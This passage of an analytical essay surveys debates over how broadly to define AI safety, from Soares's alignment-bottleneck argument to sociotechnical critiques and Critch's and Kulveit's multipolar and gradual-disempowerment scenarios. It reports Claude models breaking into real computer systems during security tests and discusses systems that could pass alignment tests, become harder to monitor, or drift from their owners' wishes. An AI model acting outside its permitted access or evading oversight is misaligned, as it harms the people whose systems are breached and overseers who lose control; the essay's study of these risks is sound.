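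The imaginary Critch then proposes global coordination, or regulation by a major state. Soares did not believe anyone could achieve this, and suggested that people who disagreed practise on pandemics, which the world had just been warned about. He also thought such measures would not relieve enough of the pressure, because officials cannot tell real solutions from false ones and an unaligned system gets cheaper to build every year.

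He still supported the attempt. He wrote that an alliance would remove much of the time pressure, and that good enough global coordination would be "a win condition". But he thought the world was nowhere near achieving it, and concluded that "in real life we're still going to need technical solutions".

If coordination could succeed, the bottleneck argument depends on a forecast about politics as well as a claim about machines. The forecast has held up only in part. Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training after a series of incidents, and that several researchers and industry leaders had come to favour slowing AI development. This is far from global coordination, but it is more than Soares's account of the politics between AI companies would suggest.

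This argument bears more directly on the textbook than the other two. A student who accepted all four premises would have good reason to concentrate on the chapter on single-agent safety and leave the longer chapter on beneficial goals for later. But the objection is to the book's priorities rather than its contents. Soares called a solution to his hard problem "necessary but not sufficient" and approved of work on other real problems. People disagree about how much work would remain once AI was aligned.

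### How unsolved alignment was in late 2026

The second premise is about very capable future systems, so evidence from present ones can support it only indirectly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) of Anthropic considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

Three incidents reported on 30 July 2026 gave some reason for doubt about the current models too. Anthropic said its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had switched off safeguards against hacking for these tests, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness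 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The company had earlier told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, according to criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relayed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It later retreated from that letter. The later explanation seems better, because either a properly closed test environment or a model that declined to break into strangers' computers would have prevented the break-ins.

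Anthropic also assessed how likely its models were to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, and its *Risk Report* (2026) rated this risk as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the previous rating had been "very low". The company first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then makes claims about the models' goals and the measures that would limit the damage if those goals were bad.

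METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

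If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do great harm, it will rise as they improve, unless something else improves too. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this worry when it listed the possibility that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow among the limitations of its argument. The review does not favour alignment over everything else, though. Supporters of widening emphasise a model's surroundings, which include safeguards, and METR did not think safeguards were the main reason the risk was low either.

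The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment "is not solved" and found that oversight of advanced systems was getting harder.

### Effort that drifts to easier problems

Critics of widening the definition of safety often complain that it dilutes technical alignment by drawing away effort or meaning. The complaint about effort also comes from Soares's post, but he was mostly complaining about other alignment researchers. He thought that most of the hours worked in the field did not go toward trying to solve the problem he expected to kill everyone. He went through about a dozen plans, nearly all of them technical, including training AI to be truthful, dividing it into narrow services, and teaching image classifiers to ask for help with ambiguous pictures.

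He compared the field to pandemic planners who turn away from the worst outbreaks and put most of their effort into getting people to eat more healthily to strengthen their immune systems. Healthy eating does some good, and so might most of the plans he criticised, but he was worried that so few people were working on the main problem. He thought it was only "normally hard", and feared that humanity would fail for lack of trying.

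This complaint becomes a case against widening the field only if researchers tend to favour problems on which they can show progress over the problems that matter most. The case also assumes that progress on the easier problems does not carry over to the hard one, and that a wider field takes people or money that would otherwise have gone to alignment.

The first assumption is plausible in any science that rewards publication, and Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to work on small problems with measurable results may strengthen the tendency. Soares would answer that a researcher can precisely measure progress on a problem that has little to do with the sharp left turn.

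Researchers disagree much more about whether progress on today's systems carries over to far more capable ones. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares with the post, compared the difference between making today's image classifiers cautious and making a very capable AI safe to the difference between building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Rebecca Gorman, who worked on the image classifiers, replied that nobody knows when or where superintelligence will arise, so researchers need a smaller version of the problem they can start on now. Her colleague Stuart Armstrong added that after many years of work on philosophy and mathematics, he expected the next theoretical insights to come from practical experiments. Christiano, whose research was among the plans Soares criticised, complained that the discussion was too vague to show him why Soares thought the work would fail.

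That disagreement also seems hard to settle with evidence soon. Some researchers told Soares that they would change their minds if language models were mysteriously bad at ethical questions. He objected that his theory did not predict this, or much more advance warning of any kind. The good behaviour of current models therefore does not count against the theory, but sceptics also have little to test before the danger arrives.

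The assumption that a wider field takes resources from alignment is the weakest in this argument, at least for specialists. A political scientist who studies arms races would probably not have studied neural networks instead. Students and donors can switch more easily, so measuring the effect on them requires data on headcounts and budgets.

If the assumptions hold, this argument counts against the textbook, because a textbook helps newcomers decide what to work on, and newcomers were the people Soares was most worried about. It also counts against the 2021 agenda, because much of that agenda's robustness work studies the failures of present-day models, and Soares doubted that such work would help with the hard problem. Returning to the narrower definition would therefore not stop the drift he described.

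His standard for a worthwhile plan doesn't exclude politics either. He valued research that would clearly solve the problem if it achieved its stated goals, even when he expected it to fail. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely independent plans of this kind, he would start to think the odds were favourable. Global coordination meets that standard, since he called it a win condition, but a lesson on corporate law like those in the textbook does not.

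### One word for one problem

Christiano's post *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (2022) is about the other half of the dilution charge, the loss of meaning. He cared about technical alignment mainly because he thought unaligned AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction.

AI companies also use alignment techniques for more ordinary purposes. A company can train its chatbot not to insult people or discuss sex, and this training is alignment work because it makes the system do what the company wants. But deciding what the chatbot may discuss is content policy. Another company could use the same techniques to train a chatbot to be rude if its customers wanted that.

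Christiano worried that the public would confuse alignment techniques with companies' policies on what chatbots may say. If companies present very cautious chatbots as the great successes of alignment, people who find those chatbots annoying may conclude that alignment just means "making AI systems inoffensive". They might then oppose all alignment research, including work intended to prevent a catastrophe. As an alignment researcher, he wanted to stay neutral on what chatbots should be allowed to say.

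Christiano was afraid that people would come to dislike alignment, but Bensinger worried that if people called image classifiers and Go-playing programs "aligned", the field would get a false sense of progress on the original problem. Soares shared this concern, complaining that researchers who studied minor features of current models and called it alignment were "watering down the term".

Both fears assume that the problem needs its own name and that people's associations with the name affect how much support the work receives. The first assumption is modest. Christiano had written in 2018 that he had no strong view on whether "alignment" was the right word, as long as some term separated the problem from others, such as understanding what humans want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Soares works, has also demanded separate names for safety and ethics. The second assumption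 is a reasonable guess about public opinion, but Christiano offered it as a worry and had no data to support it.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* (2022). He did not disagree with Christiano's worry about a backlash, but rejected the more general idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present uses. Christiano didn't hold a strong version of that idea. He considered some near-term applications of alignment plausible top priorities for people who want to do good, and thought it useful to learn from those who work on them. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings about his own priorities.

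This argument hardly applies to the textbook. Hendrycks widened the meaning of "safety" but kept "alignment" as the name of a single research area. He also moved the question of an AI system's values out of that area, which is close to the separation that Christiano had asked for.

The argument is a much stronger objection to careless uses of "safety" elsewhere. A company may use the word for a filter against swearing, a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons, and research on deceptive models. If the company then says it has doubled its spending on safety, readers learn almost nothing about whether anyone is working on alignment. Saying which kind of work the money pays for would solve this, and a broad textbook can make the same distinctions as well as a narrow one.

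### Slowing down while alignment is unsolved

Supporters of widening can accept that alignment is unsolved and argue that this makes institutions more important, not less. If nobody can set or check the goals of a very capable system, the safest course is to wait before deploying it, but a single company may find waiting too expensive. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026), who moved to METR, wrote that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. On this view, the world needs institutions that can make all the competitors slow down together.

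Cotra similarly thought that companies should keep slowing down on their own when necessary, but that a lasting reduction in the risk of losing control of AI would probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. Voluntary promises are easier to drop. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning a commitment to slow or stop by itself if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

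Soares's objection that officials cannot tell real solutions from false ones still has some force. Cotra wrote that there were no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests. An official deciding whether to approve a model would face the same uncertainty and might approve a dangerous one.

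But stopping something takes less knowledge than certifying that it is safe. An inspector who cannot calculate the strength of a bridge can still close it until someone else can. While it is closed, people lose the use of the bridge, and the pressure to reopen it grows. For AI, the pressure would also come from rivals who had not agreed to wait.

The benefit of a delay depends on what researchers do with the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers would have a 10% chance of aligning a very capable system today, and that research adds five percentage points a year. A four-year delay raises the chance to 30%. If the institution can sustain the delay for only one year, the chance is 15%, and if nobody is doing the research, it stays at 10% however long the delay lasts. The bottleneck argument and the reply to it are compatible because the benefit depends both on institutions sustaining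 the delay and on researchers making progress on technical alignment during it.

The institutions that existed in late 2026 were better at informing people than at slowing anything down. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of employees, and that METR would publish its assessments. The UK AI Security Institute had also begun helping to develop good technical practice for the industry, but wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

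## The case made by ethics and social science scholars

An institution strong enough to slow AI down would still have to decide which harms justify a delay, and someone would have to choose who decides. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, thought the safety field was poorly prepared for such questions. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a short article in *Science*, they called the field's technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions". They also pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which dealt with harms from existing products.

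*AI safety on whose terms?* proposes a sociotechnical approach, which Lazar and Nelson considered the only way to limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. Hendrycks had also written about sociotechnical systems, but mostly to explain how people and organisations contribute to accidents. Lazar and Nelson also wanted to know who decides what an AI system is for, who is accountable for it and whose values count.

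Suppose a city uses an AI model to rank applicants for public housing. Alignment research might ensure that the model follows the city's ranking rule exactly, but it would not settle who should write the rule, whether medical need should outweigh years on the waiting list, or who must answer to a family the model wrongly puts at the bottom. Technical researchers can accept this and reply that voters and courts should decide such questions, but a company that releases a model worldwide has already made many of these choices before any court sees it.

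The practical side of the proposal is less developed. The Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, reporting on a workshop that Lazar helped organise, noted that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which may have significant knowledge to offer. The role these groups should play remained an open question.

### A fatal test drive

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, compared the technical vocabulary of safety with accidents that had actually happened. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, took three problems from the 2016 paper that Hendrycks's agenda later tried to improve on, and looked for real cases of each. (They posted their paper in 2024, but its latest references are from 2020.)

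One of these problems is safe exploration, which means limiting the harm a system does while it is learning. Raji and Dobbe's main example was the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was sending cars onto public roads to collect data for its driving software, so everyone involved should have expected mistakes, but the person Uber had hired to watch the road was looking at a phone.

Uber's managers could check afterwards how test drivers had behaved, but they "rarely did so". A safety researcher might still classify this as "absent supervision", a problem with its own technical literature. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and traced the contributing failures to Uber's culture, though Raji and Dobbe give the official cause as the company's "inadequate safety culture". On either account, better software for detecting pedestrians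 would have fixed only part of what went wrong.

So far, this is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about safety culture. Raji and Dobbe went further on side effects. The 2016 paper had defined an accident as a harmful result that the designer did not intend. Raji and Dobbe objected that companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it because other people bear it.

Customers sued Netflix over the exposure of their private records in a competition to improve its film recommendations. They had grounds to sue because American law protects video records unusually strongly. Raji and Dobbe doubted that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that law. Raji and Dobbe also counted harm that people suffer before a model makes any decision, such as poor pay for workers who label disturbing material and the mass collection of photographs of faces.

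This emphasis differs from the idea of structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked for dangers that would remain even if one organisation behaved better, whereas Raji and Dobbe focused on the organisation responsible. Uber's managers, for example, could have checked on their drivers regardless of what Uber's competitors were doing. Both kinds of explanation are useful, but attributing every accident to structural causes may excuse a negligent company.

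Raji and Dobbe chose cases that fitted the three definitions, so the cases can't show how often accidents have social causes. They would need a much larger sample to support their conclusion that investigators hardly ever blame a technological malfunction.

### Three layers of evaluation

A team at Google DeepMind turned the sociotechnical argument into a plan for testing. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed three layers of evaluation, each taking in more of the setting than the last, and used misinformation as an example. They also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023 and sorted them by layer. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported the share of evaluations in each layer in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*.

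| Layer | What evaluators examine | Example: misinformation | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its technical parts, including training data | How likely the model is to make factual errors | 85.6% |
| Human interaction | People using the system, in experiments or in daily life | Whether the errors mislead people, and whether a label helps | 9.1% |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | Whether people lose trust in shared media | 5.3% |

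Each layer is a place to look for harm rather than a type of harm. Capability tests cover offensive stereotypes and energy use as well as dangerous abilities. The shortage of evaluations in the outer layers is therefore a problem for research on both bias and catastrophe. Of the 83 evaluations of how AI systems represent social groups, 17% covered whether systems associate jobs with men or women, which a researcher can measure without watching anyone use the system.

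The percentages are based on the number of evaluations, so an automated benchmark that took a month to write counts as much as a field study that took years. Some imbalance is also unavoidable, because nobody can measure a new model's effect on society before its release. Weidinger and colleagues suggested using forecasts and comparable technologies until then.

The same team soon extended the count in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed more than 200 evaluations published up to mid-December 2023 and again found few that studied human interaction or systemic impact. Such evaluations were more common for economic and environmental harms and for threats to human autonomy. Rauh and colleagues thought AI practitioners favoured automated benchmarks partly because they were familiar. Existing social science methods could fill the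 gap, such as following people over several years or observing them at work.

A more recent survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It scored each for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It left out effects on society as a whole, so its results don't update the shares in the table.

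On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of the difference comes from the method, since a developer's report scores zero on every topic it omits, while outside studies were included only if they covered at least one topic. The trend among developers is more informative. Their reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023 and stayed low. Their reporting on bias also declined, although it recovered in the last quarter studied, when the sample had only eleven models. An employee of one developer told the researchers that, in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay".

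Outside researchers can test a finished model for bias without its developer's help, but they can't find out how much energy the training used or how much the data workers earned unless the developer discloses it. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation work at all. The companies that hold the evidence decide whether to publish it, which is a concrete example of the accountability question Lazar and Nelson raise.

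### Reliable models and safe systems

Dobbe, by then at Delft University of Technology, returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The paper responded to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of nearly 300 pages by 96 experts. Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, Dobbe relied on the work of the safety engineer Leveson, but reached more radical conclusions.

The experts had defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe thought this focus on outputs confused safety with reliability, which a component can have by itself. Reliability isn't enough for safety, since a facial recognition system can work perfectly and still be used to persecute a minority. It isn't always necessary either, since aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying can still be safe because crews can update the forecasts with live measurements and pilots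 train for sudden changes.

Dobbe also disliked how the experts discussed malfunctions that cause harm the user didn't intend. Once developers know how a model tends to fail, they can foresee the harm, and it is unrealistic to expect ordinary users to catch the error. Calling such harm "unintended" may shift responsibility from the company to its customers.

The most far-reaching argument concerns what Leveson called the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel, so developers can keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should do. Dobbe considered large generative models an extreme example and called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe suggested that simpler models or other tools may make more sense in many safety-critical settings.

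The argument does not fully support that conclusion. If an unreliable weather forecast can be part of a safe aviation system, an unreliable general-purpose model could also be part of a safe system, provided the people and procedures around it catch its errors. Dobbe's argument works better against the claim that a model is safe wherever anyone uses it, because no test of the model could support that claim.

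The experts also took a broader view than the title of Dobbe's response suggests. Their list included risks to labour markets, privacy and the environment. Dobbe credited them with recognising the need for system safety, but objected that they concentrated on technical remedies and left it out of their summary.

### Scholars who refused the merger

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, did not want the study of present harms to become part of a field concerned with human extinction. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender, 2023), she wrote that regulators need science that investigates real harms, not "glorified press releases about existential risks". In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she denied that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies and traced how people have used the idea to allocate resources.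 If she is right, the field of "AI safety" is based on a confused category, however broadly it is defined.

The most detailed attack came from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 paper, they coined the name TESCREAL for a group of ideologies they believed was behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced these ideologies to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argued that the same discriminatory attitudes remain common among people trying to build AGI.

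Their paper also contains an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, contrasts systems that have specific applications with undefined systems such as AGI. Engineers need to know what a system is for, as they do with a braking system, before they can design a suitable test, so nobody can design one for a system that is supposed to do everything. This argument is close to Dobbe's objection and has the same limit, because developers can still test for particular dangers such as help with making weapons.

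The criticism most relevant to the broadening of safety is about how companies use the word "safety". Jaiswal (2025) reports in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, that they accused companies of "co-opting safety". In their view, a company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products and gains power. DAIR's page about the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, similarly describes the language of safety as a way "to evade accountability".

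The historical argument is the weaker part of their case. Even if every idea on the list descended from eugenics, this would not show whether an advanced AI system could escape human control. Brennan asked in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* whether the label is informative at all. The complaint about companies is stronger, because companies benefit when the public sees them as guardians against the danger they are creating. The complaint applies much less to people such as Soares, who supported global coordination to stop unsafe systems and had no product to defend.

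Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research organisation, doubted that a broader definition would help. After US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech that included present harms in AI safety, Chen (2023) argued in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that the speech still anchored policymaking to "safe AI". A promise to make a certain kind of AI safe offers little to people who think an organisation should not use it at all.

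*The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power* (2023), for example, describes American police forces using facial recognition to identify Black people who had protested against police racism. More accurate software would keep police from arresting the wrong person because of a mistaken match, but it would also make it easier for them to track people for taking part in a protest.

### Power in the textbook

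The critics charge that a safety field built around extinction takes over the topics of AI ethics without its questions about power. This charge can be tested against Hendrycks's textbook, though the critics were not discussing it. The charge fits the book's section on fairness best, because its discussion of COMPAS, the software that predicts reoffending, is mostly about definitions. *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power* quotes Gebru's complaint that people often discuss bias only "in the sense of equalizing performance across groups".

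Even if a court chose the best definition of fairness and made COMPAS satisfy it, defendants might still ask who decided to use such software, whether they can challenge its predictions and what happens to the people it labels dangerous. A chapter about giving AI systems beneficial goals draws readers' attention to the choice of definition and away from these questions.

Hendrycks discussed inequality as something free markets do not correct by themselves, and the governance chapter covers how to distribute access to AI and its benefits. These are questions about power in the ordinary sense, since the answers would leave some people richer or more influential than others.

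The charge is largely wrong about concentration of power. The first chapter treats it as a catastrophic risk, and Hendrycks warned that a small group could use AI for surveillance, persuasion and warfare to make its control of society permanent. He worried about corporations as well as governments. But he put this risk under malicious use, which suggests deliberate harm. The companies that Raji and Dobbe described mostly harmed people without malice. They controlled a system, and the people it harmed had little influence over it.

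Hendrycks's book leaves most present harms aside on the grounds that others already address them well. The survey by Reuel and colleagues only partly supports this reason. Outside researchers study bias in detail, but they often lack the information they need to study energy use and the treatment of data workers, and developers are publishing less about their environmental impact than they used to. The book can reasonably leave these subjects to other people, but its readers should not assume that those people are already addressing them adequately.

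### Dangers without case studies

Defenders of the safety field can reply that whether a danger is real does not depend on who warns about it, and that catastrophic risks need their own methods. Raji and Dobbe wanted researchers to validate safety problems through real cases, and Bender wanted them to investigate real harms. Researchers can do both with biased software, because it leaves records and its victims can describe what happened to them. But the first case of someone engineering a pathogen with help from AI could kill millions of people, so researchers have to study that danger in advance, with forecasts, deliberate attempts to misuse models and experiments on weaker systems.

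The contrast between real harms and speculation is also less sharp than it was in 2023. The break-ins that Anthropic reported in July 2026 are a documented case of models acting outside their permitted limits. Raji and Dobbe's approach suits this case, since its causes were partly organisational.

Separate methods don't require separate definitions, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. Specialists in catastrophic risk also can't decide alone how much risk is acceptable. Technical researchers can help estimate whether a plan would meet a limit such as the one Hendrycks suggested for existential catastrophe. But choosing that limit, and what to give up to meet it, affects billions of people who have no say in how companies build AI.

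## Would well-aligned models be enough?

If every AI model did what its operator intended, some danger would remain, because models would also obey terrorists. It is harder to say how much danger would remain if most operators were decent people who wanted to stay alive and in charge. Some researchers think such people could still lose control of their future, either by competing with each other or by gradually handing AI the work that makes society depend on them. Others think this is very unlikely unless alignment has failed somewhere.

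### A web of automated companies

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause. (He published them a year before Soares wrote an imaginary conversation with him.) "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors exist side by side. The main story goes like this:

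1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's finances, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job.
2. Firms that automate their management pull ahead, so their competitors have to do the same.
3. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they increasingly deal with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join up with robotic factories in a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
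4. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the staff, who receive generous pay-offs. The firms abandon human-run banks for digital currencies, so regulators have few records to inspect.
5. People enjoy plentiful, cheap goods, which makes it almost impossible to prove in court that the firms do any harm. Even the boards can't tell whether their firms are serving people or just keeping them content.
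6. People eventually realise that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the firms and cannot stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changed the details of the story but kept the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or fall behind.

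He called this kind of process "robust" because it carries on when someone interferes with one participant, and "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to keep one person away.

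Critch acknowledged that the idea is close to structural risk, but he put more emphasis on the feedback that keeps such a process going, which in the story is the competitive pressure to produce. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take its place. Critch thought the world would arguably still need AI systems with strong preferences against human extinction, along with a less competitive economy.

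Comparing Critch's three versions makes it easier to see that they all assume firms nearly always switch to the most efficient method available. One reader who greatly admired the post doubted this, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. The versions also share an ending, but that doesn't make the ending more likely, since Critch wrote all three.

### What happened to the shareholders?

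In the comments, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the machines in these stories are not aligned with their owners. Paul Christiano developed the objection. He agreed that an aligned firm would automate everything, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but said it would still pay the proceeds to its shareholders or spend them on what the shareholders wanted. If food and oxygen ran short, its automated chief executive would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity, and would explain to the board what was going wrong.

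Critch answered by adding a missing step to the scenario. At first, the automated executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match the board's wishes. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer. The executive may warn that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch considered this executive highly aligned because it was following the board's instruction to go faster.

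Christiano considered a system misaligned if it keeps its owners happy with each decision while moving further from what they really want. He wrote that such a system is a central example of what alignment research is trying to prevent.

Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Critch saw alignment as a matter of degree and warned against treating "almost perfectly aligned" as "perfectly aligned". He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This is a good warning if each of a million decisions carries its own small chance of an irreversible mistake, but it matters much less if the owners can notice and correct mistakes. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but he thought the firms in the story would be poorly aligned by any measure.

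They also disagreed about how much it costs to care about people. Critch feared that firms interested only in growth would quickly outcompete the rest. Christiano thought they would win very slowly. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of their income and he saves only 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, his share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is even smaller. His wealth would grow by a factor of

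10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

which leaves him with about 69% of his original share.

That supports Christiano, but the result depends on how much people need to spend on themselves. With a savings rate of 50%, his share would fall to about 1%. He would still be around 100 times richer than before, so the loss of share would be a disaster only if the price of land, food or safety had risen faster than his wealth.

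Carl Shulman, another commenter, argued that honest AI advisers would tell governments that unregulated automation was going to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves, and that the governments would then act, much as they have avoided nuclear war. A handful of governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the danger.

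Critch was less confident. He estimated a chance of 10% or more that competing cultures would give up control of their technology this century and that humanity would die out as a result. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. In a later post, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), he put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover of control to AI at 50%. These numbers are personal judgements, and the large change from 10% or more to 50% is a reason not to rely on either figure.

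Aligned systems could also be bad at their job. Critch had told a second story, the "flash war", in which two countries threaten each other with automatic retaliation and a false alarm sets off a war. A commenter adapted it so that nobody intends any harm. Both countries' AI systems sincerely advise making such threats, and the leaders trust the advice because the systems are better than people at so many other things. This is a real but fairly narrow gap in the claim that alignment is enough, because the leaders would have to hand over an irreversible decision without first testing whether the systems could foresee a war.

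Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for an alignment newsletter, thought the production web required people to fail both at aligning AI and at coordinating with each other. If they became much better at either, the story would no longer be very plausible. This seems the fairest reading, because it is hard to explain why no firm uses its wealth to keep its owners alive unless the AI is misaligned, or why the boards give up their meetings unless people fail to coordinate.

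Shah guessed that technical researchers would do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but he thought their interest in a topic mattered more. Critch agreed enthusiastically with the second point. He steered new researchers towards cooperation because he expected companies to fund alignment work anyway, since they want products that follow instructions.

### Losing influence without a takeover

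Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and his co-authors made a broader argument that doesn't depend on a production web. They began by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems cannot function without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

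In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of income for more than a century. Companies supply coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work, wages shrink and companies have less reason to make what people want. Companies can copy AI systems cheaply and don't have to pay them a minimum wage. People may stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which would speed up the shift to AI labour.

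Kulveit and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising wages would be very weak evidence that people were safe.

Ideas and customs used to need human minds to spread, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now create and pass on culture too. Kulveit and colleagues gave the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so the case shows only that machines can help a cultural pattern persist.

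States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compared a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to present-day states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. Norway is one exception. It has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil. This suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before they stop needing their citizens' work.

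For each system, Kulveit and colleagues described a milder and a more extreme outcome.

| System | Milder outcome | Extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer, but a shrinking share of economic activity is for their benefit | AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and materials, and people struggle to afford necessities |
| Culture | Human art flourishes in niches, while AI makes or selects most of what people see | Harmful ideologies spread through AI and no longer need to keep their human followers alive |
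| State | People still vote, but AI systems write and apply much of the law | The state treats people as a threat or a nuisance, under laws they cannot understand |

Kulveit and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that the three systems would correct each other, as when a government regulates a market. Influence between the systems can work against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape public policy and public attitudes.

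Fixing the problem in one system can also move it to another. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people have an income, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Finally, companies, governments and individuals each gain something by handing more over to AI, so the same temptation exists in all three systems.

Each AI system could carry out its instructions while society drifted away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore thought that aligning individual systems was not enough, and that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the drift. They suggested partial measures, such as taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI delegates to represent them. But they expected limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that gave up the economic benefits might fall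 behind one that did not.

### Asking the machines for advice

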